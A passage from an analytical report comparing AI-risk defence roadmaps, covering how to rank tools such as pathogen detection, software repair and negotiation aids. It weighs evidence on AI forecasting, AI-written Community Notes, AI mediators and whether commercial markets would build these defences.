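| Personal decision aids | Included (s) | Included (s) | Absent (i) | Included (i) | Included (s) | Absent (i) |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

Some of these entries could reasonably be different. Buterin proposes no negotiation tool as such, but he discusses pol.is, which finds points of agreement between groups. His hardware switch could enforce an international pause, with random inspections to check that manufacturers had installed the chips. IFP presents its 2025 hardware project as a way to build trust and limit misuse, but a treaty could use the same checks. Zaremba mentions alignment research but not its automation.

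The "first" entries need even more caution. Zaremba says where the OpenAI Foundation starts, but doesn't rank the tools within its four areas. Buterin's three routes to an AI takeover cover most of the tools he lists here, so they don't show which he would put first. His grants are more informative, and they began with airborne disease. For IFP's 2025 collection, the only evidence is that three of the seven security proposals concern finding or preventing software flaws. Only Forethought's *Concrete projects* states a ranking, and it starts with a project that isn't among the ten.

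Pathogen detection and software repair appear in every column except Forethought's sketches. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the documents' different purposes, and two documents from the same organisation can differ as much as documents from different organisations. IFP went from four of the ten tools to all ten in less than six months, using the same market test, because its aims had widened and it was listing ideas instead of finished proposals. Forethought went from ten tools to five because its sketches cover only reasoning and coordination.

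### Six criteria

The rest comes from six criteria, which the authors weigh differently.

**Size of the harm.** In a podcast about the memo with her colleague Fin Moorhouse, Vaintrob says she focuses more on the cases that matter most for existential risk than on broad defence. This favours automated alignment research over, say, a scam filter. IFP also counts ordinary harms, citing a list of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis, that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. IFP thinks today's problems may remain the most important ones, and a reader who agrees might rank several of its science projects above everything in the table.

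**Time until the threat** is one of Zaremba's main criteria, and a near threat favours tools that people can finish quickly. Buterin thinks superintelligence could take five years or fifty, a range wide enough to justify almost any order.

One reason the roadmaps order the tools differently is disagreement about which tools would arrive without extra help. Moorhouse doubts that people worried about existential risk can do much to speed up cyber defence, because the security industry is very large and he expects AI companies to spend billions protecting themselves. Vaintrob answers that governments clearly invest too little, and that biology companies may too. Both could be right, because a bank and a small laboratory may get the same tool years apart. Forethought adds that even where the market would eventually correct underinvestment, it might take a year or two.

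Forethought's case for judgement and coordination tools rests mainly on their effect on other defences. Buterin similarly says that groups could use collaboration tools to coordinate funding for any of his other domains. But a tool may also do harm by speeding up AI in general. Forethought thinks negotiation tools would hardly do this, except by adding to the hype around AI, and might even slow AI slightly by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Automated research is more likely to speed AI up. Someone who fears faster AI above all would therefore rank negotiation tools higher and might rank automated alignment research lower.

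**Chance of adoption.** Vaintrob worries that people may not adopt epistemic or coordination tools. Software that scores pundits does little good if nobody looks at the scores. Her design for negotiation has a harder problem, because every party has to trust an AI delegate to negotiate for it. Each party would tell its delegate its preferences and what it was willing to disclose. The delegates would work through far more proposals than people have time for, then bring back a deal for the people they represent to accept or refuse. This could allow talks with more parties and more issues. But if five governments each had a 70% chance of agreeing to take part, and decided independently, all five would agree only about 17% of the time.

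Vaintrob suggests, among other things, improving systems that people already use. For example, researchers could create a benchmark for how well informed people are after using an AI product, and companies might compete to do well on it. Buterin would start with cryptocurrency communities, which like trying new tools and make real decisions together. Testing tools there is a good way to find faults, but success wouldn't tell us much about whether a foreign ministry would use them.

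**Risk of misuse.** Buterin gives misuse more weight than the others do, through his condition about central control. Forethought worries about particular coordination tools, such as software for making binding commitments, which could also let people make credible threats or commit humanity to a choice before it understands the consequences. The title of Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that it now selects tools with this risk in mind, but the sketches still include much better monitoring, which a government could use against its own citizens.

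### How timing can reverse the order

A simple model shows how these criteria interact. Suppose a tool would arrive by default in month D, and extra effort brings it forward by *a* months. The threat arrives in month T. If T is later than D, the tool would have been ready anyway. If T is earlier than D − a, even the accelerated tool comes too late. The effort makes a difference only if T falls between those dates and the tool then works, which it does with probability *e*:

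gain = e × P(D − a < T < D)

The gain is the increase in the chance that a working defence is ready when the threat arrives. All the numbers below are invented. For simplicity, each tool faces its own threat, which is equally likely to arrive at any time in the period shown.

| Tool | D | a | Months in which the effort helps | e | Gain if the threat comes within 24 months | Gain if it comes within 12 months |
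|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 6 | 1 | 5 to 6 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Pathogen detection | 30 | 12 | 18 to 30 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Negotiation | 20 | 8 | 12 to 20 | 0.2 | 6.7% | 0 |

For pathogen detection, only months 18 to 24 fall within the longer period. That is a quarter of the period, and half of that is 12.5%. Over 24 months, pathogen detection ranks first and software repair last. Over 12 months, software repair ranks first, and effort on the other two achieves nothing because even their accelerated versions arrive too late.

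With these numbers, software repair comes first if the threat is certain to arrive within about 14 months, negotiation if the period is about 15 to 21 months, and pathogen detection if it is longer. So people who agree on everything about the tools could still choose different ones to build first, because they expect the threat at different times.

However, the defence against the nearer threat doesn't always come first. If the cyber threat comes within 12 months and the biological one within 24, software repair gains 4.2% and pathogen detection 12.5%, because a month's effort adds little to a repair tool that companies are about to release anyway. The model also shows a limit to IFP's test. Effort can help a tool that would otherwise arrive late, but if the tool is very late, even a long speed-up may not get it ready in time.

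The model treats each threat as a single event, so it understates the value of tools that defend against repeated threats. Attackers target software every day, so getting a repair tool a month early prevents some of that month's attacks. A pathogen monitor that arrives too late for one pandemic may still detect the next one, so its actual gain in the 12-month case is more than zero.

The model also leaves out the size of the harm and the cost of accelerating each tool. If the pandemic would be ten times as bad as the cyberattack, pathogen detection's lead in the 24-month case grows from six times to sixty. But if the harms are equal and accelerating pathogen detection costs more than six times as much as accelerating software repair, software repair prevents more harm per dollar. The model also covers each tool separately, so it leaves out any help that one tool gives another.

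### The disagreements that change the order most

The date of the threat can change the order, but the authors differ less sharply about it than about other things. IFP's 2030 deadline is close to Buterin's five-year scenario, and both acknowledge a lot of uncertainty. Three other disagreements matter more, and small changes to the 24-month case show how.

Negotiation could rank first if its effect on other defences is counted. Suppose a negotiation tool produces an agreement in month 12 that delays the biological threat by six months. A pandemic due between months 12 and 18 would then come after the accelerated pathogen monitor was ready. This adds 2.5 percentage points to negotiation's gain of 6.7% (a quarter of the period, times 0.2 for the agreement and 0.5 for the monitor). If the agreement helped three defences by that much, negotiation's total would be 14.2%, ahead of pathogen detection.

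Default arrival could do the same for software repair. The tool may be six months away for a large company, but a small hospital might not be using it until month 18. If effort brought that forward by eight months, the gain would be 16.7%, the highest of the three. This is a good reason for the foundation to concentrate on organisations with few resources, even if Moorhouse is right about the industry as a whole.

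Misuse could move the negotiation tool to last place. If speeding it up also created a 5% chance of harm as bad as the threat, perhaps because a small group used it to take power, its net gain would fall from 6.7% to 1.7%, below software repair. Forethought warns about this kind of harm but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

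## Do better judgement and coordination arrive in time to help the other defences?

In the last example, negotiation could overtake pathogen detection only if its agreements helped other defences. Forethought and FLF expect judgement tools to help in the same way, because a ministry that sees dangers more clearly should make better decisions about vaccines, software and treaties, and about which to pay for first. Sceptics answer that such tools work slowly, that their effects are hard to measure, and that decision-makers may not use them. Both sides can agree that a tool helps only if it works, people use it, it changes their decisions, and the new decisions lower the risk. They disagree about how much of the benefit remains after these four steps.

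The timing model's invented figures illustrate how much a forecast could add. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that the threats will come within 12 months or within 24. Without a forecast, its best choice is pathogen detection, which gains 12.5% in the longer case and nothing in the shorter, an average of 6.3%. With a perfect forecast, the funder would switch to software repair in the shorter case, gaining 4.2% there and raising the average to 8.3%. The forecast adds about two percentage points, a third as much as the work on pathogen detection.

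If the forecasting tool cost the same as that work, it would have to improve three such decisions, each about a separate and equally serious danger, to do as much good. If funders acted on only three in ten of its forecasts, it would have to inform ten decisions. So the case for judgement tools depends on their informing many decisions, and it weakens quickly if few people act on the results.

### AI forecasters against human forecasters

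Forecasting has the clearest evidence, because predictions can be checked against what happens. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap has narrowed faster than projected. In its spring tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI forecasters with ten professionals on 99 questions about events in the first months of 2026, hiding the professionals' answers so the AIs couldn't copy them. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal performance, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the remaining difference could easily be chance. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten individually outscored every AI system.

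On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the top two places in an earlier Cup that year and an AI came third. Jeffrey Liang built the September winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

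The Cup is weaker evidence than it sounds. The entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the questions cover only about four months. The scoring also rewards forecasts that stay close to the truth for longest, which may favour a program that monitors the news continuously. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

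A third comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026.

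Together these results make it likely that AI can match very good human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers. AI is also far cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes a week, while one startup charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

Choosing a defence involves harder questions. A funder might want to know how much buying air filters now would reduce the chance of a severe pandemic by 2032. The answer depends on cause and effect, on events years away, and partly on how fast AI improves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's researchers, describes all of these as unsolved or untested:

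- **Conditional forecasts** ask what will happen if someone takes a particular action. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions.
- **Causal forecasts** ask what the action itself would change. Governments buy masks when an outbreak looks likely, so pandemics may follow mask purchases even though masks help. The institute is testing AI on this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.
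- **Long-range forecasts** take too long to score, so there is hardly any record of AI's performance on them.
- **Forecasts of AI progress** have been too low year after year, from people and machines alike. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. The blog counts this as another failure.

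The last weakness is especially awkward in a tool meant to help people prepare for AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of a Forethought essay, *AI for Epistemics*, thinks it is part of a general pattern in which AI is improving quickly in fields with fast feedback, such as programming and mathematics, and hardly at all in long-range strategy or philosophy. Finnveden wanted AI to improve in the opposite order. The forecasting results count partly against the commenter's view because they cover politics and economics, but contests with a four-month limit also provide fairly quick feedback.

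### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes. People's ratings still decide which notes X shows.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer of fact-checking notes on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. One likely reason is that X offered posts to AI writers only after users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against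 0.18, and the difference in how many would qualify for display was not significant.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found a much bigger advantage for AI notes, which qualified for display at more than twice the rate of human notes. But it didn't limit the comparison to notes on the same posts, so Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer.

AI has made a bigger difference to the number of notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X was displaying 86% more new notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. In June, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the displayed notes while using only 22% of the raters' effort. Miller and colleagues work for X and built that writer, but an outside tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, gives a similar share for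 AI.

Notes seem to affect what people share. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46% fall in reposts after a note appeared, and another that found 62% less spread on average. Both studies predate the AI note writers. But Fortune (2025) reported that notes took an average of 14 days to appear that year, long after most false claims have spread. AI can draft a note within minutes, but volunteers still have to rate it. Of the notes without a verdict in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, and a note needs roughly ten to be displayed.

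### AI mediators

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for divided groups, has had little follow-up in real politics since 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team that built it, says there is still relatively little empirical work on whether such systems are effective. It also reports that the original machine's first drafts gave majority and minority views fair weight, but its revisions tended to give minority views too much.

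*Habermolt* (2026) also points out that although an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its answer is to let AI representatives deliberate for them, which saves time but adds another system that people have to trust.

The best recent trial, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, while an AI system played the buyer who wanted a refund. Each pair had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs, such as a refund in return for removing a bad review. The evidence that they helped the two sides reach better deals was only marginally significant.

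The human mediators were untrained online workers, so the trial doesn't show that AI can match a professional. Both kinds of mediator could also see how much each side cared about each issue. A mediator between two AI companies would first have to persuade them to reveal this, which may be the hardest part of the job. In a smaller trial, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students talked to an AI or human mediator before a simulated roommate dispute. Its main measures were the students' own ratings of feelings such as trust and confidence, which are weak evidence of whether they would reach a deal.

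### Who uses the tools, and for which decisions

Community Notes has millions of potential readers, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. AI forecasting has narrower but growing use. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy it. Mantic, a British startup, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has also worked for the British government. Researchers use the forecasts too. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes predictions from three AI companies beside those of human experts.

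These accounts include no example of a government or AI company changing a decision because of a forecast, and the trials of notes and mediators didn't measure such decisions. The third step therefore has no documented case in this evidence. This is only weak evidence against the tools, because AI forecasters became competitive only in 2026 and a ministry may not publish the advice it buys. But Forethought's argument depends on such decisions changing, and better contest scores can't show that they have.

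*Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that accurate forecasts may go unused because a probability alone doesn't tell people what to do. A minister who hears that an outbreak has a 12% chance of spreading also needs to know why, and which actions would change the figure. Human forecasters are often too slow and expensive to work through all the alternatives, whereas an AI could answer her follow-up questions in one meeting. This advantage is plausible, but many of her questions would be conditional, the kind on which AI had the weaker record. She may also not consult the AI. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues that people tend to overrate their own judgement, and that those who do are likely to dismiss other approaches.

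Deliberation can change policy without AI. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The process took 20 years, and many of those affected praised the result. AI might speed up the drafting and discussion, but it's less clear how much it would speed up the politics.

### In time for which defences?

An AI can produce a forecast in ten minutes, but a ministry that has just set its annual budget may wait nearly a year to use it. A forecast used that late would probably do little against the current wave of cyberattacks beyond affecting how quickly organisations install patches. There is more time in biology, where many spending decisions about slow defences such as air filters are still open, so a forecast that changed a budget in 2027 could still matter. Decisions about controlling much more capable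 AI may also lie ahead, but forecasters have their worst record on these.

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives a further reason to start early, building on Finnveden's point that habits of judgement can become entrenched. It argues that AI may make both good and bad judgement more self-reinforcing, because what today's models write becomes training data for later ones, and early products shape what users expect. AI may also weaken some old checks on this process, since machines could replace the many willing helpers once needed to keep a population misinformed, and institutions may adapt too slowly.

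Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of the good spiral and cults as an example of the bad one. These examples show that habits of thought can last, but not that releasing a forecasting tool in 2027 instead of 2028 would put a country on a better path. The argument also implies that mistakes do more harm. Forethought acknowledges that a flawed early system could win people's trust and then be hard to replace, in which case waiting a year for a better one might be wiser. Benefits that compound over a decade also do little against a threat that arrives next year.

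### Distrust, bias, lost skills and missing incentives

**Distrust.** Forethought accepts that people may trust these tools too much or too little, because it is often hard to say what good judgement looks like. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that an independent organisation test how truthful popular AI systems are. Li and Bakker's results are mildly encouraging, since raters of different politics liked their notes even though X labelled them as AI-written. But approving a short note about a viral post takes much less trust than letting an AI help negotiate a treaty.

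**Hidden bias** is harder to deal with, because a biased system may look reliable to everyone who uses it. The swapped-question tests that Forethought proposed, and the person replying for FLF supported, can catch favouritism but not an error that applies equally to both sides. X's AI writer, for example, learns partly from what raters have found helpful, so it could repeat mistakes that raters share. Forecasts are easier to check once enough of the events have happened.

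**Lost skills.** Forethought lists dependence on AI among the dangers. Its proposed tools for learning and reflection might counter it, but Forethought offers no evidence that they would. Community Notes already gives some reason for concern. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Yet if the company's AI writer still had its 52% share in September, when X displayed 86% more notes than before AI writers arrived, the number from everyone else had fallen by about a tenth. Volunteers may have moved on to other work or left for unrelated reasons, and the public still got many more notes. But if people stop writing notes, fewer of them will have the practice to spot a bad one.

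Better forecasts don't give leaders a reason to stop if they already see the danger and keep racing because of their rivals. Forethought answers that tools for the public would make risky behaviour harder to hide, and coordination tools could help rivals stop together. FLF's fellowship covered both kinds of tool for a similar reason. This answer is reasonable, but it relies more on coordination tools, whose best trial was about a jersey, than on forecasting tools, which have the best evidence.

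### Results that would favour each side

Better tests of the tools are the easiest to get. The Forecasting Research Institute was working on a benchmark for conditional forecasts and a new round with superforecasters. If AI did as well on conditional questions as on ordinary ones, Forethought could argue that AI was ready to help choose defences. If AI kept winning contests but stayed poor at conditional questions, the sceptics would have a good explanation for why accurate forecasts didn't lead to better choices.

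A trial of whether AI forecasts change decisions would be more informative. Researchers could ask 200 grant-makers to divide a real budget among several defences, then show a random half of them AI forecasts and let everyone revise. If the forecasts led grant-makers to reallocate a substantial share of the money, and the new allocations later proved better, that would be strong evidence for building judgement tools early. If grant-makers praised the forecasts but left their budgets unchanged, that would support the sceptics, even if the forecasts were accurate.

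A test of AI mediation should involve professional mediators and parties who have something real to lose and who decide for themselves what to reveal. More agreements that both sides kept would support Forethought's view. If the parties refused to tell the AI what they wanted, better models alone would not solve the problem.

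## Would commercial demand build these tools anyway?

A funder who pays for a useful tool achieves little if a company was about to sell the same thing. The simplest objection to all the roadmaps is that buyers decide what gets built. Banks that fear hackers pay for protection, and investors back the firms that offer it, so the defence gets built whether or not anyone has published a roadmap. Cybersecurity gives this view some support. Google was using Big Sleep to look for software flaws in 2024, months before IFP published its proposals. In June 2026 a start-up called Ent, which tries to stop attacks with small AI models running on each device, announced that it had raised $100 million in its first funding round, according to The Next Web's *The team that built Microsoft’s Security Copilot just raised $100M*.

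In its March 2025 memo, Forethought accepts part of the objection, since it expects companies to develop valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible. But investors need time to react, and they are putting so much money into AI because good opportunities remain. Extra effort should therefore bring almost any application forward at least a little. The gain may be only weeks or a few months for the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications. It may be many months or even years for those that few people would pay for, that are hard to imagine, or that something other than AI is holding back.

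These ranges are guesses, and the memo doesn't estimate when any particular tool would arrive by default. Security start-ups give a rough idea of how fast investors react in a profitable field. Trent AI, which protects businesses that use AI agents, began in 2025. By April 2026 it had a product and $13 million from investors, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Spotify leaders back London-based AI agent security startup* (2026). A grant could hardly have brought that product forward by years. But funding announcements only cover companies that exist, so examples like this can't show how long less profitable customers have to wait.

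### Why extra effort can be wasted

In the appendices, Forethought explains that an application may be hard to speed up because companies have already taken the best opportunities or because a grant would displace private money. Suppose a grant would bring a code-repair tool forward by four months if nobody else changed their plans. If investors respond by moving three-quarters as much work as the grant adds to other products, the net gain is one month. Forethought warns that progress might even return to its old path unless the funder keeps paying, but it doesn't see this as a reason to give up, because the market may adjust slowly. A grant for a pathogen monitor that no investor was considering would displace no private money, so none of the gain would be lost this way. Work of either kind could also become obsolete before it helps. Forethought therefore prefers speed-ups that bring benefits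 soon, because the near future is easier to predict.

A funder can also try to attract private investment by paying for an early version of an application. If that version shows the application is valuable, investors may pay for the rest, which adds to the grant's effect instead of cancelling it. This works only where investors expect customers, so an impressive prototype of an AI arms inspector won't attract them unless they think governments will buy the finished product.

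### Defences that are hard to sell

Some defences are public goods, which people benefit from whether or not they pay. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same code library, and a safe rewrite would cost $1 million and save each business $5,000. Together they would save $5 million, but no business would save enough to pay for the rewrite alone. With *n* users who each gain *b*, work that costs *c* is worth doing if *nb* > *c*, but a user will pay for it alone only if *b* > *c*.

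Sometimes one user is large enough to fund the work alone. A cloud company that would save $2 million might pay for the whole rewrite and let everyone else benefit, which may be partly why Google repairs code it doesn't own.

Outbreak warnings are harder to sell. A company could offer them only to subscribers, but containing an outbreak depends on telling everyone. Suppliers bear the cost of DNA screening, but most of the benefit goes to strangers. A supplier that checks its customers carefully may lose some of them to a cheaper rival that doesn't.

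Forecasts are easy to sell, so commercial demand could produce excellent forecasting systems, but their most useful predictions might stay private. A hedge fund profits from a forecast mainly while its competitors don't have it. That may fall short of the roadmaps' goals, since Forethought wants rival companies and governments to share forecasts that they all trust.

Buterin sees a further difficulty for d/acc, because minimising central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". Companies often make money through control, by cutting off customers who don't pay, enforcing patents or collecting their users' data. The designer of a vaccine that any local manufacturer may copy can't make money in any of these ways. Buterin says several of his Balvi grantees have nonetheless built successful businesses on open-source work. But if he is right about the general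 pattern, the tools that best avoid central control are also among the most likely to arrive late.

Replacing customers with donors doesn't necessarily solve this. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, which gives extra money to projects with many small donors, but he reports the criticism that it becomes a popularity contest, in which applications people see every day attract donations while the obscure libraries they depend on get nothing. He also cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Donors may be just as bad at judging how much a defence is worth to humanity, which is why his "deep funding" scheme asks jurors to compare two projects at a time.

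### Four kinds of tool compared

| Tools | Who pays | Examples of investment, 2025–26 | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated software repair | Companies with code to protect; AI developers | $2.9m for Hacktron, which finds flaws; over $117m for three other AI security start-ups | In use |
| Forecasting and research assistants | Hedge funds, large companies, some governments | Over $15m for four forecasting start-ups, some of it possibly earlier | In use |
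| Pathogen surveillance and DNA screening | Governments and foundations; DNA suppliers and their customers | – | In use, with large gaps |
| Treaty verification | Governments that sign a treaty | – | Mostly proposed |

A dash means the comparison has no figure for that tool, though private investors may well have funded it. The table also leaves out what AI developers spend on their own products, which probably exceeds all the start-up funding listed.

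Besides Ent and Trent AI, the security money went to Hacktron and Asymmetric Security. Hacktron's software tests code continuously, according to Cambridge Enterprise, one of its investors. Asymmetric uses AI to investigate break-ins and raised $4.2 million (SecurityWeek, *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*). These businesses protect their customers, and none appears to specialise in repairing code that belongs to volunteers.

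Ent raised $100 million, as much as the entire proposed budget of The Great Refactor, IFP's plan to rewrite widely used open-source code. Investors funded Ent before it had shown that its approach would work on a large scale, while The Great Refactor still had to raise its money in early 2026. Since both address software attacks, the difference is better explained by Ent having something to sell than by a general lack of interest in cybersecurity. This one comparison can't prove that The Great Refactor was the better use of money.

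Tools for judgement can attract investors when falsehoods threaten someone's business. Refute, a British company that detects disinformation campaigns, raised £5 million, according to NSSIF's *Refute raises £5 million seed round to advance AI‑powered counter‑disinformation capabilities*. Its pitch is that attackers now target commercial organisations as well as governments. NSSIF, a UK government fund, invested alongside private firms, so the money wasn't purely a response to commercial demand. And a company that pays Refute to detect lies about itself has no reason to pay for checks on claims about a war or a vaccine.

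Treaty verification has the weakest commercial case. Governments are the only obvious customers, and they would buy an inspection system only after reaching an agreement that required one. But they may refuse to agree until they have seen a working system, so an investor would have to wait for both. Some components may arrive sooner, because businesses might pay for hardware that proves what a computer is running without exposing their data. Adapting that hardware for rivals who expect each other to cheat would still take separate work.

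### Start-ups with a defensive purpose

If too few founders think of defence as a business, an investor could recruit some. Matt Clifford, cofounder of the London start-up investor Entrepreneurs First (EF), tried this soon after Buterin's first essay. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and invited founders to join a programme he would run himself. His questions for them covered most of Buterin's map, from cyber defence and pandemics to "Community notes for everything".

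EF paid participants' living costs for twelve weeks while they looked for cofounders and ideas. If it then invested, it paid $125,000 for 8% of the company, valuing it at about $1.6 million, and put in another $125,000 to convert into shares later. EF then spent twelve more weeks helping the company raise money. Microsoft offered the cohort's start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud credits.

EF doesn't appear to have published a list of the companies that came out of the programme. On his own website, Clifford, who now leads international affairs at Anthropic, names several companies that EF has funded but doesn't link any of them to def/acc. The programme started in September 2024, so its companies could have presented to investors at EF's 2025 demo day. Among two dozen companies that EF presented there, HelmGuard AI sells cybersecurity and has trials at financial firms, while Parakeet Security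 sells it to companies that use AI voices. Mutable Tactics makes software for military robots and won a competition on countering drones. Others sell video advertising tools and property management, and none of the two dozen sells outbreak monitoring or treaty verification. Any of these companies may have joined EF by another route, so outsiders can't tell how many def/acc founders kept a defensive purpose.

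Seldon Labs, a later effort that has disclosed more, runs a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco for AI security and assurance start-ups. It says that companies in its first group, including Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, raised more than $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. The accelerator, which is called Seldon Lab on its event page, says its second group had six teams, with projects including automated cyber defence for critical infrastructure and new ways of controlling AI systems.

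When a commenter asked what difference the Seldon accelerator had made, cofounder Esben Kran claimed responsibility for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6% of the $10 million. Kran also credits Seldon with making Workshop Labs' funding round succeed, so its full effect may be larger. Still, much of the money might have come without Seldon, as Forethought would expect in a field that investors already like.

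Seldon also tries to keep its companies to their purpose. It helped companies in the first group re-register as public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets a company write a social mission into its founding documents. Seldon still lists companies drifting away from the most important safety problems as one way the programme could fail. Kran says that Seldon has helped companies change to business models that are more likely to survive, and each change could lead to such drift. A start-up whose largest customers are AI developers will tend to build what those customers want.

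Other programmes have made different choices about profit. Catalyze's AI safety incubator, which ran in London in the winter of 2024–25, let founders choose between a company and a nonprofit, and eleven organisations took part. Google's programme, announced in *16 startups using AI to make our world safer* (Joyce, 2025), works with AI cybersecurity start-ups that already have something to sell. One of them, CounterCraft, builds decoy systems to lure attackers.

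In biosecurity, Renaissance Philanthropy runs an accelerator for 10 to 14 people, who finish by pitching to philanthropists and government agencies. This suggests that the organisers expect those groups to pay for the work. The field also attracts some private interest. MD One Ventures, a venture investor in national security, and the diagnostics company Randox have started an accelerator for biotech and security start-ups (Cullen, in *MD One Ventures and Randox Announce "Randox for Builders" Accelerator*). Diagnostic tests are a more natural business than monitoring networks because a new test can earn money from ordinary illnesses long before a pandemic.

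### Gaps inside profitable fields

Even in a field as profitable as cybersecurity, many of those who need protection can't buy it. Hospitals and small water companies often have old systems and few security staff, and volunteers who maintain open-source code may have no budget. Many small organisations could afford to run the AI at the costs seen in DARPA's contest, but they would still need someone to check and install each repair, and that work may cost more than the AI.

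A small utility may also buy too little protection because other people bear most of the harm from an attack. If an attack shuts off a town's water, residents go without it, while the utility loses some revenue. Better protection for rich companies could also increase attacks on poorer ones if criminals move to easier targets.

These gaps weaken the argument that funders should leave cybersecurity to the market, and they change what funders should pay for. Companies already sell scanners, but an engineer shared among twenty small utilities would have almost no competition. The OpenAI Foundation's plan to help organisations with few resources fits this reasoning better than a grant to a security start-up would.

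### How governments can create customers

Governments can also create demand for these tools and let companies build them. With a **purchase commitment**, a government or foundation promises to buy a product if it meets a set standard. In Operation Warp Speed, the US government agreed to buy Covid vaccines before regulators had approved them, so manufacturers could invest knowing they had a buyer. The same method would suit masks or pathogen sensors because a laboratory can measure their performance, but a standard for an AI negotiator would be much harder to write.

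**Liability** makes someone pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Suppose a utility has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $1 million and its customers $9 million. Protection that would prevent the attack costs $100,000 a year. The utility's expected loss is only $20,000 a year, so it doesn't buy the protection. If it had to compensate its customers in full, its expected loss would be $200,000, and it would buy it. But a utility worth only $2 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss would be only $40,000, and it still wouldn't buy the protection. Liability is therefore weakest for some of the organisations that most need protection, unless the law also requires them to carry insurance.

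Buterin's real-world example is Taiwan, which has experimented with liability for false advertising. Such a law can create demand for an epistemic tool, because anyone who might be held liable for a fraudulent advertisement has a reason to buy software that detects fraud. He gives no evidence of how well Taiwan's experiment has worked. He also warns against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

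A **screening mandate** is more direct. The DNA rule in the US AI Action Plan would require customers with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, which would put careful suppliers at less of a disadvantage. But the rule wouldn't cover buyers without federal money, and suppliers might choose the cheapest software that passes. In a Microsoft project, AI-designed proteins got past existing checks, which suggests that any mandate should require regular updates.

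### Which tools would come late

Treaty verification tools are the most likely to arrive late without help, because they have few possible customers, who may not want them until the need is urgent. Public outbreak monitoring is probably the next most likely. The technology works and is already in use, but someone has to keep paying for a national network even in years when it finds nothing. DNA screening is already a working product, but its adoption by every supplier would come late, and more research funding can't bring that about.

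Companies will probably keep building software repair and forecasting tools for customers who can pay, and a funder might gain only a few months by helping them. Repairs to volunteers' code, protection for small utilities and forecasts that rivals can share are likely to lag well behind the commercial versions. These are inferences from who would pay, since nobody has published estimates of when the tools would arrive without extra funding. Faster AI could also shorten some of the delays. If checking a repair became as easy as writing one, volunteer maintainers might need much less help, but a health agency would still have to pay people to collect samples at airports.

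## Do defensive tools stay defensive?

Even if the market would deliver a tool late, a funder still has to ask whether speeding it up would do harm. Attackers may use the tool directly. For example, a criminal could search a bank's software for flaws with a tool built to help fix them. The tool may also give a small group power over everyone else, as it would if a few officers used a confidential negotiation service to plan a coup. Or it may speed up AI in general, because methods that automate safety research can also automate research on making AI more capable. A precaution against one of these harms can worsen another. Vetting users may keep out criminals, for example, but it gives power to whoever does the vetting.

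### Software flaws and slow repairs

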